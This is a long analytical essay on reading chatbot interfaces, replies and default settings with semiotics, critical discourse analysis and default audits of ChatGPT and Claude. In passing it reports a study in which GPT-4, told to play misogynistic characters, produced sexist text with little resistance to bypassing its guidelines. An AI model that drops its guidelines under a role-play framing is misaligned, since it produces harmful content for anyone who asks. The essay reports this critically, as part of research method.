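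*The "thinking" display.* While a user waits, chat services commonly show moving dots, a spinner or the word "Thinking". Messaging apps use similar dots to show that a friend is writing. A paper by So and colleagues describes the delays as artificial, though it also proposes animations for "natural loading pauses". Many current models produce intermediate working before they answer, so the wait can be real. Designers still choose the word "Thinking", though "Calculating" would describe the same wait.

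*The disclaimer.* A line below the text box, in the smallest type on the screen, stated that Claude is AI and can make mistakes. Kress and van Leeuwen associate the bottom of a Western layout with practical information, so the line's low position alone does not make it unimportant. Its small type is better evidence that it ranked low. But the line was next to where people type, and far more of them will have seen it there than in the terms of service.

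### Swapping one element at a time

The *commutation test*, named by the Danish linguist Louis Hjelmslev, makes such readings more disciplined. It comes from structural linguistics, where linguists replace one sound in a word and ask whether the meaning changes. Replacing the "p" in "pin" with "b" produces a different word, "bin", so English speakers treat those sounds as distinct. Saying the "p" with a stronger puff of air doesn't change the word.

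On a screen, the analyst replaces one element with a plausible alternative, leaves everything else alone, and writes down what changes.

| Element | Replacement | Likely change in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "How can I help you this evening" | "Enter a request" | The host disappears, and the user seems to be operating equipment |
| "Claude" | "Text Generator" | The name describes a function instead of suggesting a person |
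| Text that appears gradually | The whole reply at once | The reply resembles a document more than speech, and the user loses a sign of progress |
| "Thinking" | "Generating text" | A mental activity becomes a mechanical one |
| Disclaimer in the smallest type | The same words in the size of the greeting | The facts stay the same, but the risk of error becomes a main topic of the screen |

A swap can also leave the meaning unchanged. If a slightly redder star suggests nothing new, an argument that depends on the exact shade of orange is probably wrong. Bezemer complains that claims about how well a form fits its meaning are impossible to disprove, because analysts can always find some reason why a designer's choice was apt. The commutation test at least lets them find that a feature means nothing in particular.

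Older versions of a product give analysts ready-made alternatives to compare with its current design. *Between the grid and composition*, by Djonov and van Leeuwen, compares PowerPoint's default layouts from 2003 and 2007 and finds that the later options were less explicit about how they arranged a slide. But versions usually differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference changed the meaning.

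*8bit-GPT* (Sheta, 2025) describes an artwork of the same name by Hala Sheta, who ran a chatbot inside a simulated 1990s Macintosh system and projected it in black and white onto the screen of a real Macintosh Plus. Users could type only one line at a time. If a reply failed to arrive, the program displayed a message such as "Robot dozed off...". Sheta wanted to make a familiar product strange so that people would notice it as a tool.

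Fifteen people at the University of Waterloo used Sheta's chatbot for five to ten minutes and then gave interviews. They rated its usability at 57 out of 100 on average, on a questionnaire where typical products score about 68. The low score fit Sheta's aim of making it inconvenient. Some participants said the bulky equipment reminded them that computing happens in a physical place. One found it hard to connect with the chatbot, and another thought the exposed hardware looked like a brain and wondered whether it was alive.

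8bit-GPT changes too many things at once to work as a commutation test, though Sheta doesn't present it as one. It has an old look, slow responses, an older model (Llama 2) and a slangy tone, so no one can tell which of these people were reacting to. A stricter version would show the same replies at the same speed in an old window and a modern one.

The project also shows why inferring intent from a design is risky. Many participants were frustrated that they could type only one line while the chatbot replied with several, and some felt they were losing control of the conversation. Sheta explains that the imbalance was an accident caused by incompatible software, but a critic could easily interpret it as a deliberate comment on power.

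### Do chat interfaces overdo the human metaphor?

So and colleagues use readings like these to argue that chat interfaces take the comparison between a program and a person too far. A good metaphor, they say, helps people understand something new but always leaves out differences. The chat layout comes from messaging apps, so people talk to a language model in the same layout they use with friends. Greetings, pauses and text that appears gradually strengthen the comparison. The interface shows the differences mainly in small print, and it leaves out the data, human labour and energy behind the reply. So and colleagues conclude that people come to take the metaphor literally, which in extreme cases leads to delusion and harm.

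They propose two ways to weaken it. Designers could make the machinery visible, for example by presenting the chatbot as a generator with a display of its energy use, or by showing users what the system has inferred about them. They could also exaggerate the human features until they feel wrong, as with an imagined chatbot presented as a company employee who claps loudly after everything the user types.

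The argument about what the screen emphasises is convincing, because anyone can check the size of the disclaimer and look for information about energy or labour. The claim about delusion needs different evidence, because So and colleagues tested no interface on users, and the harmful cases they cite involved people who also read what the chatbot wrote. ELIZA had no logo or animated dots, yet Weizenbaum's secretary wanted privacy with it. The 8bit-GPT participants used a 1980s computer and still tried to find out whether the chatbot was sentient, although Sheta had told them to "talk to it". The words may matter more than the layout around them, as Maeda's role-play prompts also suggest.

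The messaging layout is also familiar to anyone who uses a phone. So and colleagues accept that their alternatives would be less convenient and argue that some inconvenience encourages people to think. Putting thought ahead of convenience is reasonable, but it is also a value judgment, and someone who wants a quick translation may not share it.

Other metaphors are partial too. The generator metaphor draws attention to energy but not to accuracy. In *A step-by-step semiotic understanding of LLMs and chatbots through interdisciplinary dialogue*, Thibault and Allois (2025) prefer to describe the technology as a tool that supports human writing. This description fits a chatbot that polishes a letter, but it fits less well when a chatbot acts by itself whenever an email arrives.

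### When two analysts disagree

The main objection to this approach is that two analysts can interpret the same sign differently. Claude's orange star, for example, could suggest a spark of inspiration, the sun or a footnote asterisk.

One remedy is to list rival readings and look for evidence that would distinguish them. When a learner makes a mistake in Duolingo's app, a bright red "Continue" button appears below a less conspicuous one marked "Explain my answer". The Duolingo study takes this as a sign of the designers' teaching philosophy, in which small errors needn't interrupt communication. A more suspicious reading is that the company wants learners to keep moving through lessons. The red may also just mean "wrong", since the panel around the correction is light red too. A screenshot taken after a correct answer would help test this. If the button is green there, the colour marks the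 error and is poor evidence for either of the other readings, though the button's position and prominence would still need explaining.

*The ecology of a digital environment*, a doctoral dissertation that uses ecofeminist theory, examines Word for the Macintosh from version 1.0 to version X and finds that its use of business and computing language grew. This gives some support to Kvåle's reading of Word, because the two analysts started from different theories. However, both were looking for social values in software and might have missed a more ordinary explanation.

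Interviews show what a sign means to the people who use it. Sheta learned from them that the one-line limit annoyed some participants but helped another phrase things more precisely. Interviews are less useful for finding what people take for granted. Thirteen of the Norwegian students handed in written reflections with their grammar trees, and Kvåle reports that none mentioned the work of drawing the trees in Word. An analyst who relied on those reflections would have concluded that the software didn't matter.

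Explicit codes, meaning written rules for classifying what is on the screen, make a reading repeatable. "Human-like" is too vague to be a code. "Contains a first-person pronoun, a face, a human first name or a verb for a mental activity" is much better. Two people should apply the rules separately and report how often they agreed, with a correction for luck. A common measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

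Suppose two coders each mark 10 of 50 screen elements as human-like, and they agree on 40 of the 50, or 80%. Two coders who each marked a fifth of the elements at random would agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Correcting for this chance agreement gives a kappa of (0.80 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.38, which is rather poor.

High agreement between coders would show that the rules are clear, but two coders from the same university can overlook the same things. Coding also cannot settle whether a first name on a screen is friendly or misleading. That depends partly on what users believe about the program and partly on what the person judging thinks a company owes its users.

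### Prompts as signs

Much of what a chatbot's user sees depends on what they have just typed, but the method so far treats the screen as fixed, like a poster. Peirce's three-part sign is useful because it includes the interpreter. Thellefsen and colleagues treat the prompt as the representamen, the user's goal and subject matter as the object, and the model's processing and reply as the interpretant. The reply then becomes a new sign for the user, who interprets it and writes the next prompt.

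Users help shape the style of the replies they receive. Thellefsen and colleagues contrast "Write a love letter to the moon", whose wording invites emotion and metaphor, with a request to summarise the moon's effect on tides. Prompts also rely on shared conventions, so "Compare" calls for contrasts and "Once upon a time" calls for a story. An analyst who quotes a gushing reply should quote the prompt too, and preferably the exchange before it.

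The greeting is also part of this chain. In January 2026, ChatGPT's start screen displayed "Where should we begin?", which presents the user and the program as partners in a conversation. A user who accepts that framing may write a chattier prompt and get a chattier reply. A sign on the screen could plausibly affect the model's behaviour this way, but Thellefsen and colleagues offer a theory with invented examples and don't measure whether people write like this.

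Their account is also incomplete for commercial chatbots. It treats what the user submits as the sign, but the model usually also receives the company's system prompt, and sometimes saved details about the user, so the reply is an interpretant of more than the user's words. A user who finds the chatbot oddly cheerful may reword the question several times without learning that the company's instructions caused the tone.

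## Critical discourse analysis of interfaces and replies

Most of what a chatbot user sees is prose, and linguists can look for values in it through critical discourse analysis, the close study of how language in use sustains or challenges power. The best-known version comes from the British linguist Norman Fairclough. In *Critical Discourse Analysis and the Marketization of Public Discourse*, Fairclough (1993) set out to trace links between wording and power that the people involved may not notice. He suggested that these links help keep power in place partly because they are hard to see.

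### Three levels

Fairclough's method examines a piece of language on three levels:

- The *text* is the wording itself, including vocabulary, grammar and order.
- *Discourse practice* is how people produce, distribute and read the text, including the familiar kinds of writing it borrows from.
- *Social practice* is the institutions and relations of power around it.

He demonstrated the levels on adverts for lecturers from May 1992. The University of Newcastle upon Tyne's advert began, "Applications are invited for a Lectureship". The sentence doesn't mention who is inviting or applying, which makes the university seem distant and official. Sheffield City Polytechnic called itself "we", addressed the reader as "you" and used the headline "Make an Impact on the Next Generation". It also wrote "you will be committed to teaching" rather than "you should be", which turns a requirement into a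 story about the reader's future.

At the level of discourse practice, Fairclough found that Sheffield had mixed product advertising and corporate publicity with the traditional academic notice. At the level of social practice, he connected this mixture to government pressure on universities to compete like businesses. He also looked through *The Guardian* and found that most adverts for marketing jobs resembled Sheffield's. This was a quick check, but it gave his claim about borrowing some support from outside the adverts he was analysing.

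Discourse practice is harder to study in a chatbot's reply because no one person wrote it. Gillings, Kohn and Mautner (2024), in *The rise of large language models*, compare an ordinary collection of texts to labelled items in a storage cupboard, and a language model's output to something out of a food blender. Someone analysing a newspaper article can look up its writer and the newspaper's politics and owner. For a chatbot's reply, Gillings and colleagues suggest considering the prompts, training data, fine-tuning and algorithms. Companies publish only some of this, so an analyst can often describe a reply's wording with confidence but has to guess how the reply was produced.

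### What to mark in a text

Fairclough (2003), in *Analysing Discourse*, provides a checklist with twelve headings. Five features are enough to begin with for a short reply:

- *Actors.* Who acts, and who is acted on? Fairclough quotes Tony Blair, then the British prime minister: "The modern world is swept by change". Because "change" is a noun here, nobody has to be doing the changing. Fairclough's alternative sentence names multinational corporations and governments.
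- *Modal verbs.* Words such as "must", "should", "may" and "can" indicate how firmly a writer commits to a fact or an obligation.
- *Presuppositions.* What does the sentence take for granted? Turning it into a question is a useful test, because a presupposition survives. "Did your poor diet cause this?" still assumes that the diet is poor.
- *Pronouns.* Who belongs to "we", and what relationship does "you" set up?
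- *Omissions.* Which people, causes or options are missing? Every text leaves out nearly everything, so the analyst has to explain why a reader could have expected the missing item.

### An invented reply, line by line

The reply below is invented for practice. Suppose a user writes, "My manager keeps giving me extra work and I'm exhausted. What should I do?" The chatbot answers:

1. It's great that you're taking charge of your wellbeing.
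2. Workloads have been rising everywhere, and burnout can happen to anyone.
3. You should set firmer boundaries and build a morning routine to restore your resilience.
4. It may also help to talk to your manager.
5. We can work through this together. Shall we start with your mornings?

*Line 1* praises the user for something the user hadn't mentioned. It presupposes that the user has taken charge and that the problem is about wellbeing, although the user had described a problem with a manager.

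*Line 2* leaves out the manager. The user's sentence had an actor ("My manager keeps giving me extra work"), but in "Workloads have been rising" the workloads seem to rise by themselves. "Burnout" is also presented without a cause, as something that "can happen to anyone".

*Line 3* makes the user the actor, and "should" makes the advice firm. "Firmer" presupposes that the user's boundaries were too weak, and "restore" presupposes that the user's resilience has run down.

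Line 4 weakens "should" to "may", and "also" makes the conversation with the manager an extra. The line mentions the manager again, but as someone to talk to rather than someone who could take the work away again.

*Line 5* uses "we" to present the user and the program as partners. It lets the user decide whether to begin, but it suggests the user's mornings as the topic.

The reply doesn't mention refusing the work, asking for overtime pay, discussing the problem with colleagues, contacting a union or checking the law on working hours. A reader could expect at least one of these because they are ordinary options for an overworked employee.

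This analysis supports the value claim that the reply presents overwork as a matter of the employee's habits. A more innocent reading is that the advice has the user as its actor because the user asked "What should I do?" and a chatbot can't instruct the manager. That explains much of line 3, but not why line 2 omits the manager or why the only firm advice concerns boundaries and mornings.

As for discourse practice, the reply combines the language of counselling, self-help articles and coaching. The wording alone can't show whether this mixture came from training or from a system prompt, but an analyst could rephrase the question several times and see which features persist. The analyst would also need to learn how people read the reply, since some may follow the routine and others may skip to line 4.

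At the level of social practice, the analyst asks who gains if employees treat overwork as a personal problem. Employers might, but Fairclough calls a representation ideological only if analysts can show that it helps establish, maintain or change relations of power. Showing that here would require evidence about readers, such as whether employees who get this kind of advice complain less. Fairclough adds that an ideological claim can still be true, and a morning routine may well help a tired person.

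### Nine questions for an interface

Line-by-line analysis suits a reply better than a whole product. For products, Sano-Franchini uses *critical interface analysis*, a method she set out in a 2018 study of Facebook. It has nine questions, which fall into three groups:

| Purpose | Questions |
|---|---|
| Identify the people and their circumstances | Who is the main user, and who else uses the interface, has a stake in it or benefits from it? In what surroundings will people use it? What memories, skills and histories does it rely on? |
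| Describe how it works | What tasks, interactions and relationships does it make possible? What kinds of content does it present? What principles organise it? What are its affordances and limits, and what and whom does it leave out? |
| Interpret its values and emotional tone | What cultural and ideological values and assumptions does it convey? What emotions and bodily responses does it allow and encourage? |

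The question about surroundings is easy to overlook. An office worker whose employer can read the messages may use the same chat screen as a teenager in their bedroom at night.

In the Facebook study, Sano-Franchini argued that the design favoured brevity and speed, limited users' contact with differing views, and encouraged feelings such as amusement, anxiety and suspicion more than curiosity and empathy. She concluded that the design contributed to political polarisation, but the nine questions can't establish that effect.

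In 2023, Chen and Wang adapted the list when they compared Twitter with the Chinese platform Sina Weibo. They added questions about users whose lives cross national borders, such as how these users deal with an interface whose values compete with their own. Similar questions apply to chatbots. Gillings and colleagues report that 93% of the words in ChatGPT's initial training set were English, which may affect the replies a Thai or Swahili speaker gets.

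Sano-Franchini defines critical work as work that connects a product to larger systems of money and power and tries to change the unjust ones. An analyst who accepts this definition starts with a political commitment, which opponents of critical discourse analysis consider a weakness.

### Dighton's reading of ChatGPT

Dighton worked in the same tradition while teaching writing to undergraduates, and analysed ChatGPT's screens from 2023 and 2024. One screen included the line "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Dighton argues that such disclaimers let ChatGPT keep producing content without any promise that it is accurate or safe.

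The wording supports this reading. "Can" indicates that mistakes are possible but not how often they occur. "Check" is a command that makes finding errors the user's job. "Important info" presupposes that the user can tell which information is important, but someone asking about an unfamiliar subject may not be able to.

Dighton also compared the warning with the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI's March 2023 report on the model's risks. In it, OpenAI warned that AI systems could reinforce "entire ideologies, worldviews, truths and untruths", but nothing like that appeared on the chat screen. This comparison is the most convincing part of the analysis because it identifies a specific risk that OpenAI had documented, rather than complaining generally about omission. It doesn't show why OpenAI left that risk off the screen.

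Dighton uses the term *affective flirtations* for appeals to friendship and trust that lower users' resistance. In October 2023, Dighton asked GPT-4 to explain how it worked to someone with basic computer knowledge. The reply compared GPT-4 to a friend who had spent years reading millions of books, articles and other texts. Dighton treats such language as an invitation to accept ChatGPT as one would a human friend.

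One reply is weak evidence for that conclusion. The prompt called for a simple explanation, and comparing a machine to a person is a common way to give one. Repeating the prompt and then asking for similar explanations of a search engine or a car engine would help. If ChatGPT used the friend comparison only when explaining itself, Dighton's reading would be more plausible, though the effect on users' resistance would still be untested.

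ChatGPT's screen has changed since then, so the analysis is now evidence about the product of 2023 and 2024.

### Two studies of replies

Wanthong, Wongyod and colleagues (2026), in *A Discourse Analysis of Ethical Communication and Power Dynamic in Artificial Intelligence*, used Fairclough's framework to study customer-service chatbots in Thailand. They analysed 14 simulated conversations from two corporate case studies and identified three discourses, or recurring ways of presenting things:

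- "hidden transparency", in which a human-like persona obscures what the customer is dealing with
- programmed emotional responses
- conversational structures that limit what users can do

They concluded that the design of such communication mainly serves corporate interests.

Simulated conversations are a reasonable way to examine a design, because a researcher can pose as a customer with a complaint, try each option and keep a full record. But a simulation can't show how real customers respond to scripted sympathy, and 14 conversations is a small sample for a conclusion about AI communication in general. The conclusion about corporate interests also needs a comparison with human call-centre staff, who follow scripts and express programmed sympathy too, to see whether the chatbots limited customers more.

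*Serving customers through chatbots* (2024) reports a discourse analysis of 7,167 conversations between customers and one online retailer's chatbot over two years. The researchers found seven themes in the chatbot's effects on customers' experience, some good and some bad. The data include what customers actually wrote, but they come from a single company and have no comparison group.

*Feminism is Essential, But…*, a paper from an education conference in April 2026, examines how ChatGPT represents feminism. The researchers told GPT-4 to write in various genres as feminists, sexists and misogynistic literary characters. They analysed the results using Theo van Leeuwen's approach to studying how texts represent people and their actions. ChatGPT wrote favourably about feminism when playing a feminist, but in misogynistic roles it produced sexist text, with little or no resistance to bypassing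 its ethical guidelines.

Varying the persona was a good way to test how much the output depends on the prompt, and the effect was clearly large. As with Maeda's role-play prompts, though, the results are weak evidence of how the model behaves by default. Measuring any political slant in its default behavior would require asking many questions about feminism with no role assigned. GPT-4 also dates from 2023, so newer models may behave differently.

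### The case against the method

Linguists were arguing about critical discourse analysis long before chatbots like ChatGPT. Stubbs (1997), in *Whorf's Children*, criticises its data and theory while sympathising with its aims. The title refers to Benjamin Lee Whorf, who argued that a language influences how its speakers think. Henry Widdowson was less sympathetic and called the method interpretation in support of belief. Their criticisms include these:

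- *Analysts choose examples that fit.* Someone who quotes two gushing replies out of hundreds may have picked them because they gush.
- *They fix their conclusions beforehand.* An analyst who is sure that companies exploit customers can interpret a warm greeting as manipulation and a curt one as cost-cutting. If any greeting would have confirmed the belief, this one is no evidence for it.
- *They assume effects on readers from the text.* The wording of the invented reply might lead employees to blame themselves, but it might also annoy them into calling a union.

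*Critical Discourse Analysis and Its Critics* (Breeze, 2011) reviews twenty years of objections to the field, including the complaint that it concentrates on what is bad about texts.

The problem of fixed conclusions is especially awkward when a chatbot tries to be balanced. In *Reflexive AI the politics of prompting*, Bacchi (2026) discusses an analysis of a Chinese education policy in which ChatGPT described holding two interpretations together as "fairer". Bacchi argues that this imposes a neutrality with political effects. It can, because treating two positions as equals helps the weaker one. But choosing one side would also have political effects, so the criticism is convincing only if the analyst can identify whom the neutrality favours in that case.

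Fairclough accepts some of this. He writes that every analysis is selective, because the analyst chooses the questions, and that features of a text do not automatically change what readers think or do. He also recommends supplementing close reading with counts from a corpus, a large collection of texts that a computer can search.

### Sampling, counting and asking readers

Researchers can answer much of the criticism by how they design a study. In *When LLMs Enter Everyday Feminism on Chinese Social Media*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2026) examined advice from DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, that people had shared on the platform RedNote under the heading of "women's growth". They collected 2,245 posts through ten new accounts, then removed duplicates and used written criteria to exclude irrelevant posts, which left 430. For the discourse analysis they took all 139 posts with broad questions,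 such as how women can live without regrets, so they could not pick only the replies that suited their argument.

Two people coded the replies using a shared codebook and settled disagreements in weekly meetings. For each piece of advice, they recorded the goal, the resources it required and the action it recommended. Of 842 goals, 666 (79%) involved adapting to existing social structures and 176 (21%) involved pursuing power or rights. In the career and work category, 103 goals concerned the woman's own advancement and nine concerned workplace equity.

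Readers can use counts like these to test the conclusion. The largest group of "adapting" goals, with 121, was staying healthy, and it is debatable whether this is a way of adapting to gender inequality. But leaving those goals out only lowers the share from 79% to 76%, so the result doesn't depend on including them.

Zhang and colleagues also classified 3,211 comments beneath the posts to study how readers responded. Most commenters welcomed the advice, while some questioned or rejected it. Only six of the 430 posts sharing the replies were negative, and four of those complained of gender bias in career advice. Comments are better evidence of how readers respond than an analyst's guess, but they come from people who chose to write them and don't show whether anyone followed the advice.

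The researchers also stated that they are Chinese academics who support gender equality, have lived mainly in big cities, and may not represent the views of rural or less literate women. This helps readers look for bias, though it doesn't remove it. For example, readers might check whether researchers who favour structural change were too quick to label personal ambition as conformity.

The sample is limited to replies that users thought worth sharing, and some prompts were worded in a way that encouraged a particular kind of answer. For example, "How can ordinary girls quickly improve themselves?" is already a request for self-improvement. Asking DeepSeek the same questions about men would help show how much of the pattern is specific to women.

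### What texts do and whether they persuade

Some of the most careful recent work is on AI executives' writing rather than chatbots' replies. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) analysed 14 texts from 2017 to 2025 for excessive trust in technology as a solution to social problems. He coded individual sentences, subtracted the number opposing this outlook from the number supporting it, and used the scores to choose passages for close reading. The executives' positions varied widely and moved further apart after ChatGPT's launch. He had no evidence about the texts' effect on audiences, so he made no claims about it.

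Barkett's *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) studies two essays from autumn 2024, *The Intelligence Age* by OpenAI's Sam Altman and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Barkett argues that both present the arrival of very capable AI as the next stage of history instead of the result of decisions by companies and investors. For instance, Altman's phrase "deep learning worked" leaves out everyone who paid for it or built it. Barkett keeps to the same limit, saying explicitly that the analysis covers what the essays do, not whether they persuade readers, and treats them as attempts, which may fail, to establish a vision of the future.

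Barkett also considers whether Amodei's opening worry about sounding grandiose or like a propagandist is ordinary caution. Barkett checks whether the caution narrows the claims that follow and concludes that it doesn't. The same test applies to chatbots, since "I'm not a doctor" changes little if the diagnosis that follows is as confident as it would have been without the disclaimer.

The study is less cautious about causes. Barkett suggests that the similarities partly reflect the two companies' position, but both texts are essays by chief executives about the future of their own industry, and the genre might account for much of the resemblance. Barkett also mistakenly calls "deep learning worked" a passive construction. It is an active sentence whose verb takes no object, but it still leaves out the people involved, so the error doesn't undermine the interpretation.

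### Out-of-date facts about the technology

A critical reading can also rest on an outdated technical claim. Sano-Franchini wrote in 2025, "These technologies are not improving", and cited reports that newer versions of ChatGPT made more factual errors. Models have improved greatly since then, and the inference was weak even at the time, because a model can make more errors of one kind while getting much better at other things.

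The statement was one of five reasons she gave for doubting that a future full of generative AI is inevitable, so that argument is now weaker. The nine questions still apply, because even when a model is good, it is worth asking whom its interface benefits and whom it leaves out.

Smaller errors can mislead an analyst in the same way. Gillings and colleagues wrote that ChatGPT could process only about two thousand words. That figure came from a 2020 paper and was out of date by the time their article appeared in 2024. An analyst who relied on it would blame the limit when a chatbot ignored a complaint from 3,000 words earlier, and would not look for another explanation, such as how the company had trained the model to handle complaints.

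## Auditing the default settings

Most people take a default to be just how the product works, so they are less likely to notice it than a label or a reply. A default also reaches more people than any optional feature. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) calls ChatGPT's default model "the daily driver for hundreds of millions of people". When OpenAI changes that model, it changes the replies for everyone who hasn't picked another.

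### Why people keep defaults

*Preference Dynamics in Sequential Consumer Choice with Defaults* gives three common explanations for why people keep defaults. Accepting a default saves effort. People may also treat it as a recommendation, assuming the company had a reason for choosing it. And switching away can feel like losing something. For example, a person may leave a chatbot's memory on because they don't want to look for the setting, assume the company knows best, or don't want to lose what the chatbot has stored.

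Organ donation is the usual textbook example of how defaults affect what people do. More than 95 percent of people are signed up in countries where they are donors unless they object, but the share can be below 20 percent in countries where they have to volunteer. These countries also differ in other ways, so the default may not explain the whole gap.

Controlled comparisons give a smaller figure. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. Each dataset compared an opt-out choice, where the option applied unless people declined it, with an opt-in choice, where they had to ask for it. Opt-out raised uptake by an average of 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In the 38 datasets where people chose between two options, uptake rose by about 27 percentage points. So if 40% of people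 would tick an empty box, about 67% might leave a pre-ticked box ticked.

Of the 58 studies, 46 showed a clear positive effect, ten showed no clear effect and two showed a negative one. Jachimowicz and colleagues put the I² statistic at 98%, which means that nearly all the variation came from differences between the studies rather than chance. Defaults influenced consumer choices more than environmental ones. They also worked better when people saw them as a recommendation or as the existing state of affairs. Time may matter too. In *The Limits of Defaults*, White and colleagues (2021) found that defaults had little or no advantage when people had longer to decide.

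Journals may also prefer to publish striking results. This problem appears serious for nudges, a broader group of techniques that steer people's choices without removing options. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) describes a reanalysis in which the average effect of nudges fell to about zero after a correction for unpublished studies. For defaults, Jachimowicz and colleagues' correction instead suggested that eight studies with larger effects were missing, and adding them raised the average effect to 0.80. The researchers advise caution because such checks are unreliable when results vary this much.

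Replication Index also points out that an average is at best the centre of a spread of effects and doesn't give the effect of any particular intervention, so the 27 points don't predict the effect of a chatbot setting. An organ-donation form shows people the box, but chatbot users may not know that there is a training switch. Someone who doesn't know about the switch can't treat its position as a recommendation or be reluctant to change it.

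### A four-step audit

1. *List each default.* Open a new account and enter the starting state of every setting in a dated inventory.
2. *Count the steps to change it.* Start from the chat screen, and count the steps to change it back as well. Note whether the change lasts or the user has to repeat it in every chat.
3. *Ask who gains if nobody changes it.* The company, the user and third parties such as advertisers can all gain from the same default.
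4. *Look for the share of users who change it.* The company usually has this figure and outsiders usually don't.

Like a model, a setting can change while its name stays the same. ChatGPT has offered several levels of thinking time for its reasoning models, which work through a question at length before answering. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the "Standard" level, saying that users preferred faster responses, and also shortened "Extended" by mistake. It restored "Extended" on 4 February, so people who had chosen longer thinking got less of it for more than three weeks.

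Published figures on how many users choose a setting should also be interpreted carefully. In September 2026, OpenAI changed the permissions for people who newly connect medical records or fitness data to ChatGPT. Unless they have changed their general settings, ChatGPT can now use the data whenever it is relevant without their approval each time, though sensitive actions, such as emailing the data to someone, still require approval. OpenAI said it made the change because more than 70% of its Health users already allowed this.

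Following the majority is a sensible way to choose a default, but new users who would have refused access to their medical data now have to find the setting and turn it off. The change also makes later figures harder to interpret. If OpenAI reported next year that 95% of users allowed this access, that figure would include both people who wanted it and people who never checked the setting.

### Memory, training, personality and advertising

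The table applies the first three steps to ChatGPT, based mostly on OpenAI's release notes up to 30 October 2026. The last column is a judgement.

| Setting | Starting state | How to change it | Who gains if nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Apparently on; check on a new account | Settings, or a command on the memory summary page | Users repeat themselves less; OpenAI has a product that is harder to leave |
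| Use of chats for training | On in Dighton's 2023–24 account; check again | Data controls in the settings | OpenAI, and users of later models |
| Personality | "Default" | Personalization menu in the settings | Users who like the current tone |
| Personalised advertising (Free and Go plans) | Check on a new account | Ad controls | OpenAI and advertisers; users may see more relevant ads |
| Device location | Off | Data controls in the settings | Users who want privacy |
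| Personalisation in temporary chats | Off | A choice when starting the chat | Users who want privacy |

The last two rows show that not every OpenAI default is set to collect or use as much data as possible. An audit that listed only the suspicious defaults would miss this.

*Memory.* In June 2026, OpenAI began introducing a version of ChatGPT's memory that updates automatically and keeps the details that ChatGPT "determines are most important". Users can tap an icon below a reply to see which memories and past chats helped personalise it, though OpenAI warns that the list may be incomplete. They can also delete their memories and turn the feature off with one command. This does not delete their past chats, and ChatGPT may make new memories from those chats if they turn memory on again. A fresh start therefore takes more than that one command, and the auditor should count all the steps to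 the result the user wants.

*Training.* ChatGPT's training switch also affects chats that seem to be outside the ordinary history. If a user saves a temporary chat, it becomes a regular chat and follows the account's training preference. Locking a chat with a PIN hides it from the history, but the training preference still applies, even though a user could reasonably assume that a locked chat was private in every sense.

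In August 2025, Anthropic began asking users of Claude's consumer plans to let it train on their chats. Existing users saw a pop-up with a prominent "Accept" button for the new terms and, below it in smaller type, a training switch that was already on. Anyone who clicked the button without touching the switch agreed to the new terms, to training, and to Anthropic keeping their data for five years instead of 30 days.

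The pop-up was more transparent than a switch several menus deep, because every existing user had a chance to see it and could refuse with one extra tap. But the layout made the choice look like part of accepting the terms. Anthropic could have offered two equal buttons, "Allow training" and "Don't allow training", with neither preselected. Whether the screen obtained valid consent is a separate legal question. An auditor looking at Claude today should check on a new account whether the switch still starts on.

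*Personality.* Since December 2025, ChatGPT users have been able to ask for more or less warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headings and lists. These controls help support claims about the values behind the defaults, because they show that OpenAI could have chosen other levels.

ChatGPT's default behavior keeps changing. On 22 January 2026, OpenAI updated the system prompt to make GPT-5.2 Instant, then the default model, more conversational. On 10 February it made the same model's tone "more measured and grounded", and in May a new default model brought fewer "gratuitous emojis". A person who never opened the settings got all three versions in less than four months. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) suggested that the May changes could make people rely on ChatGPT more, but listing the settings can't establish that effect.

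In March 2026, OpenAI removed a style called "Nerdy" and moved everyone who had selected it to the default personality. A later count of users on the default would have included people who had deliberately chosen another style.

OpenAI began testing ads in February 2026 with some adults in the United States on the Free plan and Go, its cheapest paid plan. By June it had started introducing them in Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the UK. Plus and more expensive plans have no ads. OpenAI labels the ads, separates them from the answers and keeps users' chats from advertisers. Users can dismiss an ad, find out why they are seeing it, delete their ad data and manage how ads are personalised.

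If ad personalisation is on, OpenAI can choose ads using past chats and memories as well as the current conversation. The memory default therefore affects advertising too, and an auditor who checked the two settings separately would miss the connection. In June 2026, OpenAI extended its improved personalisation to the Free and Go plans, which carry ads. Plus and Pro subscribers, who see no ads, got the improvements first, so the extension doesn't show that OpenAI improved memory to sell ads.

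### ChatGPT's model router

OpenAI has published before-and-after figures for one change of default. Until August 2025, ChatGPT users who wanted a particular model generally had to choose it from a menu. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 that month, it added a router, software that chose either a fast, cheap model or a slower reasoning model for each question. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* explains the case for the router: most users didn't know different models existed, and those who did often couldn't tell which one suited a question.

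Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reported that the share of free users who used a reasoning model each day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers who did so had risen from 7% to 24% (quoted in Willison, 2025).

These figures allow a rough estimate of how many people got reasoning only because of the change. Suppose the share who would have picked a reasoning model by hand had stayed the same. Then, of the people who used one after the change:

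share who would not have picked it = (share after − share before) / share after

For free users this is at least (7 − 1) / 7, or about 86%, because the earlier share was below 1%. For Plus subscribers it is (24 − 7) / 24, or about 71%.

The estimate shows how far a default can reach, but it doesn't measure the default effect as Jachimowicz and colleagues define it. People in those studies could accept or decline the preselected option. The router chose the model itself, so a free user who received a slow, careful answer had not necessarily agreed to it. The figures also don't show whether the answers were better or people liked them.

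The assumption behind the estimate is doubtful too. GPT-5 launched with a great deal of publicity, and some people may have sought out its reasoning mode who would have ignored the old ones. SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, reported that the number of free users exposed to reasoning models rose sevenfold on the first day, when curiosity was presumably high. OpenAI also removed older models from the menu at launch. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* reports that OpenAI soon added modes users could select themselves, so later figures would mix the router's decisions with users' own.

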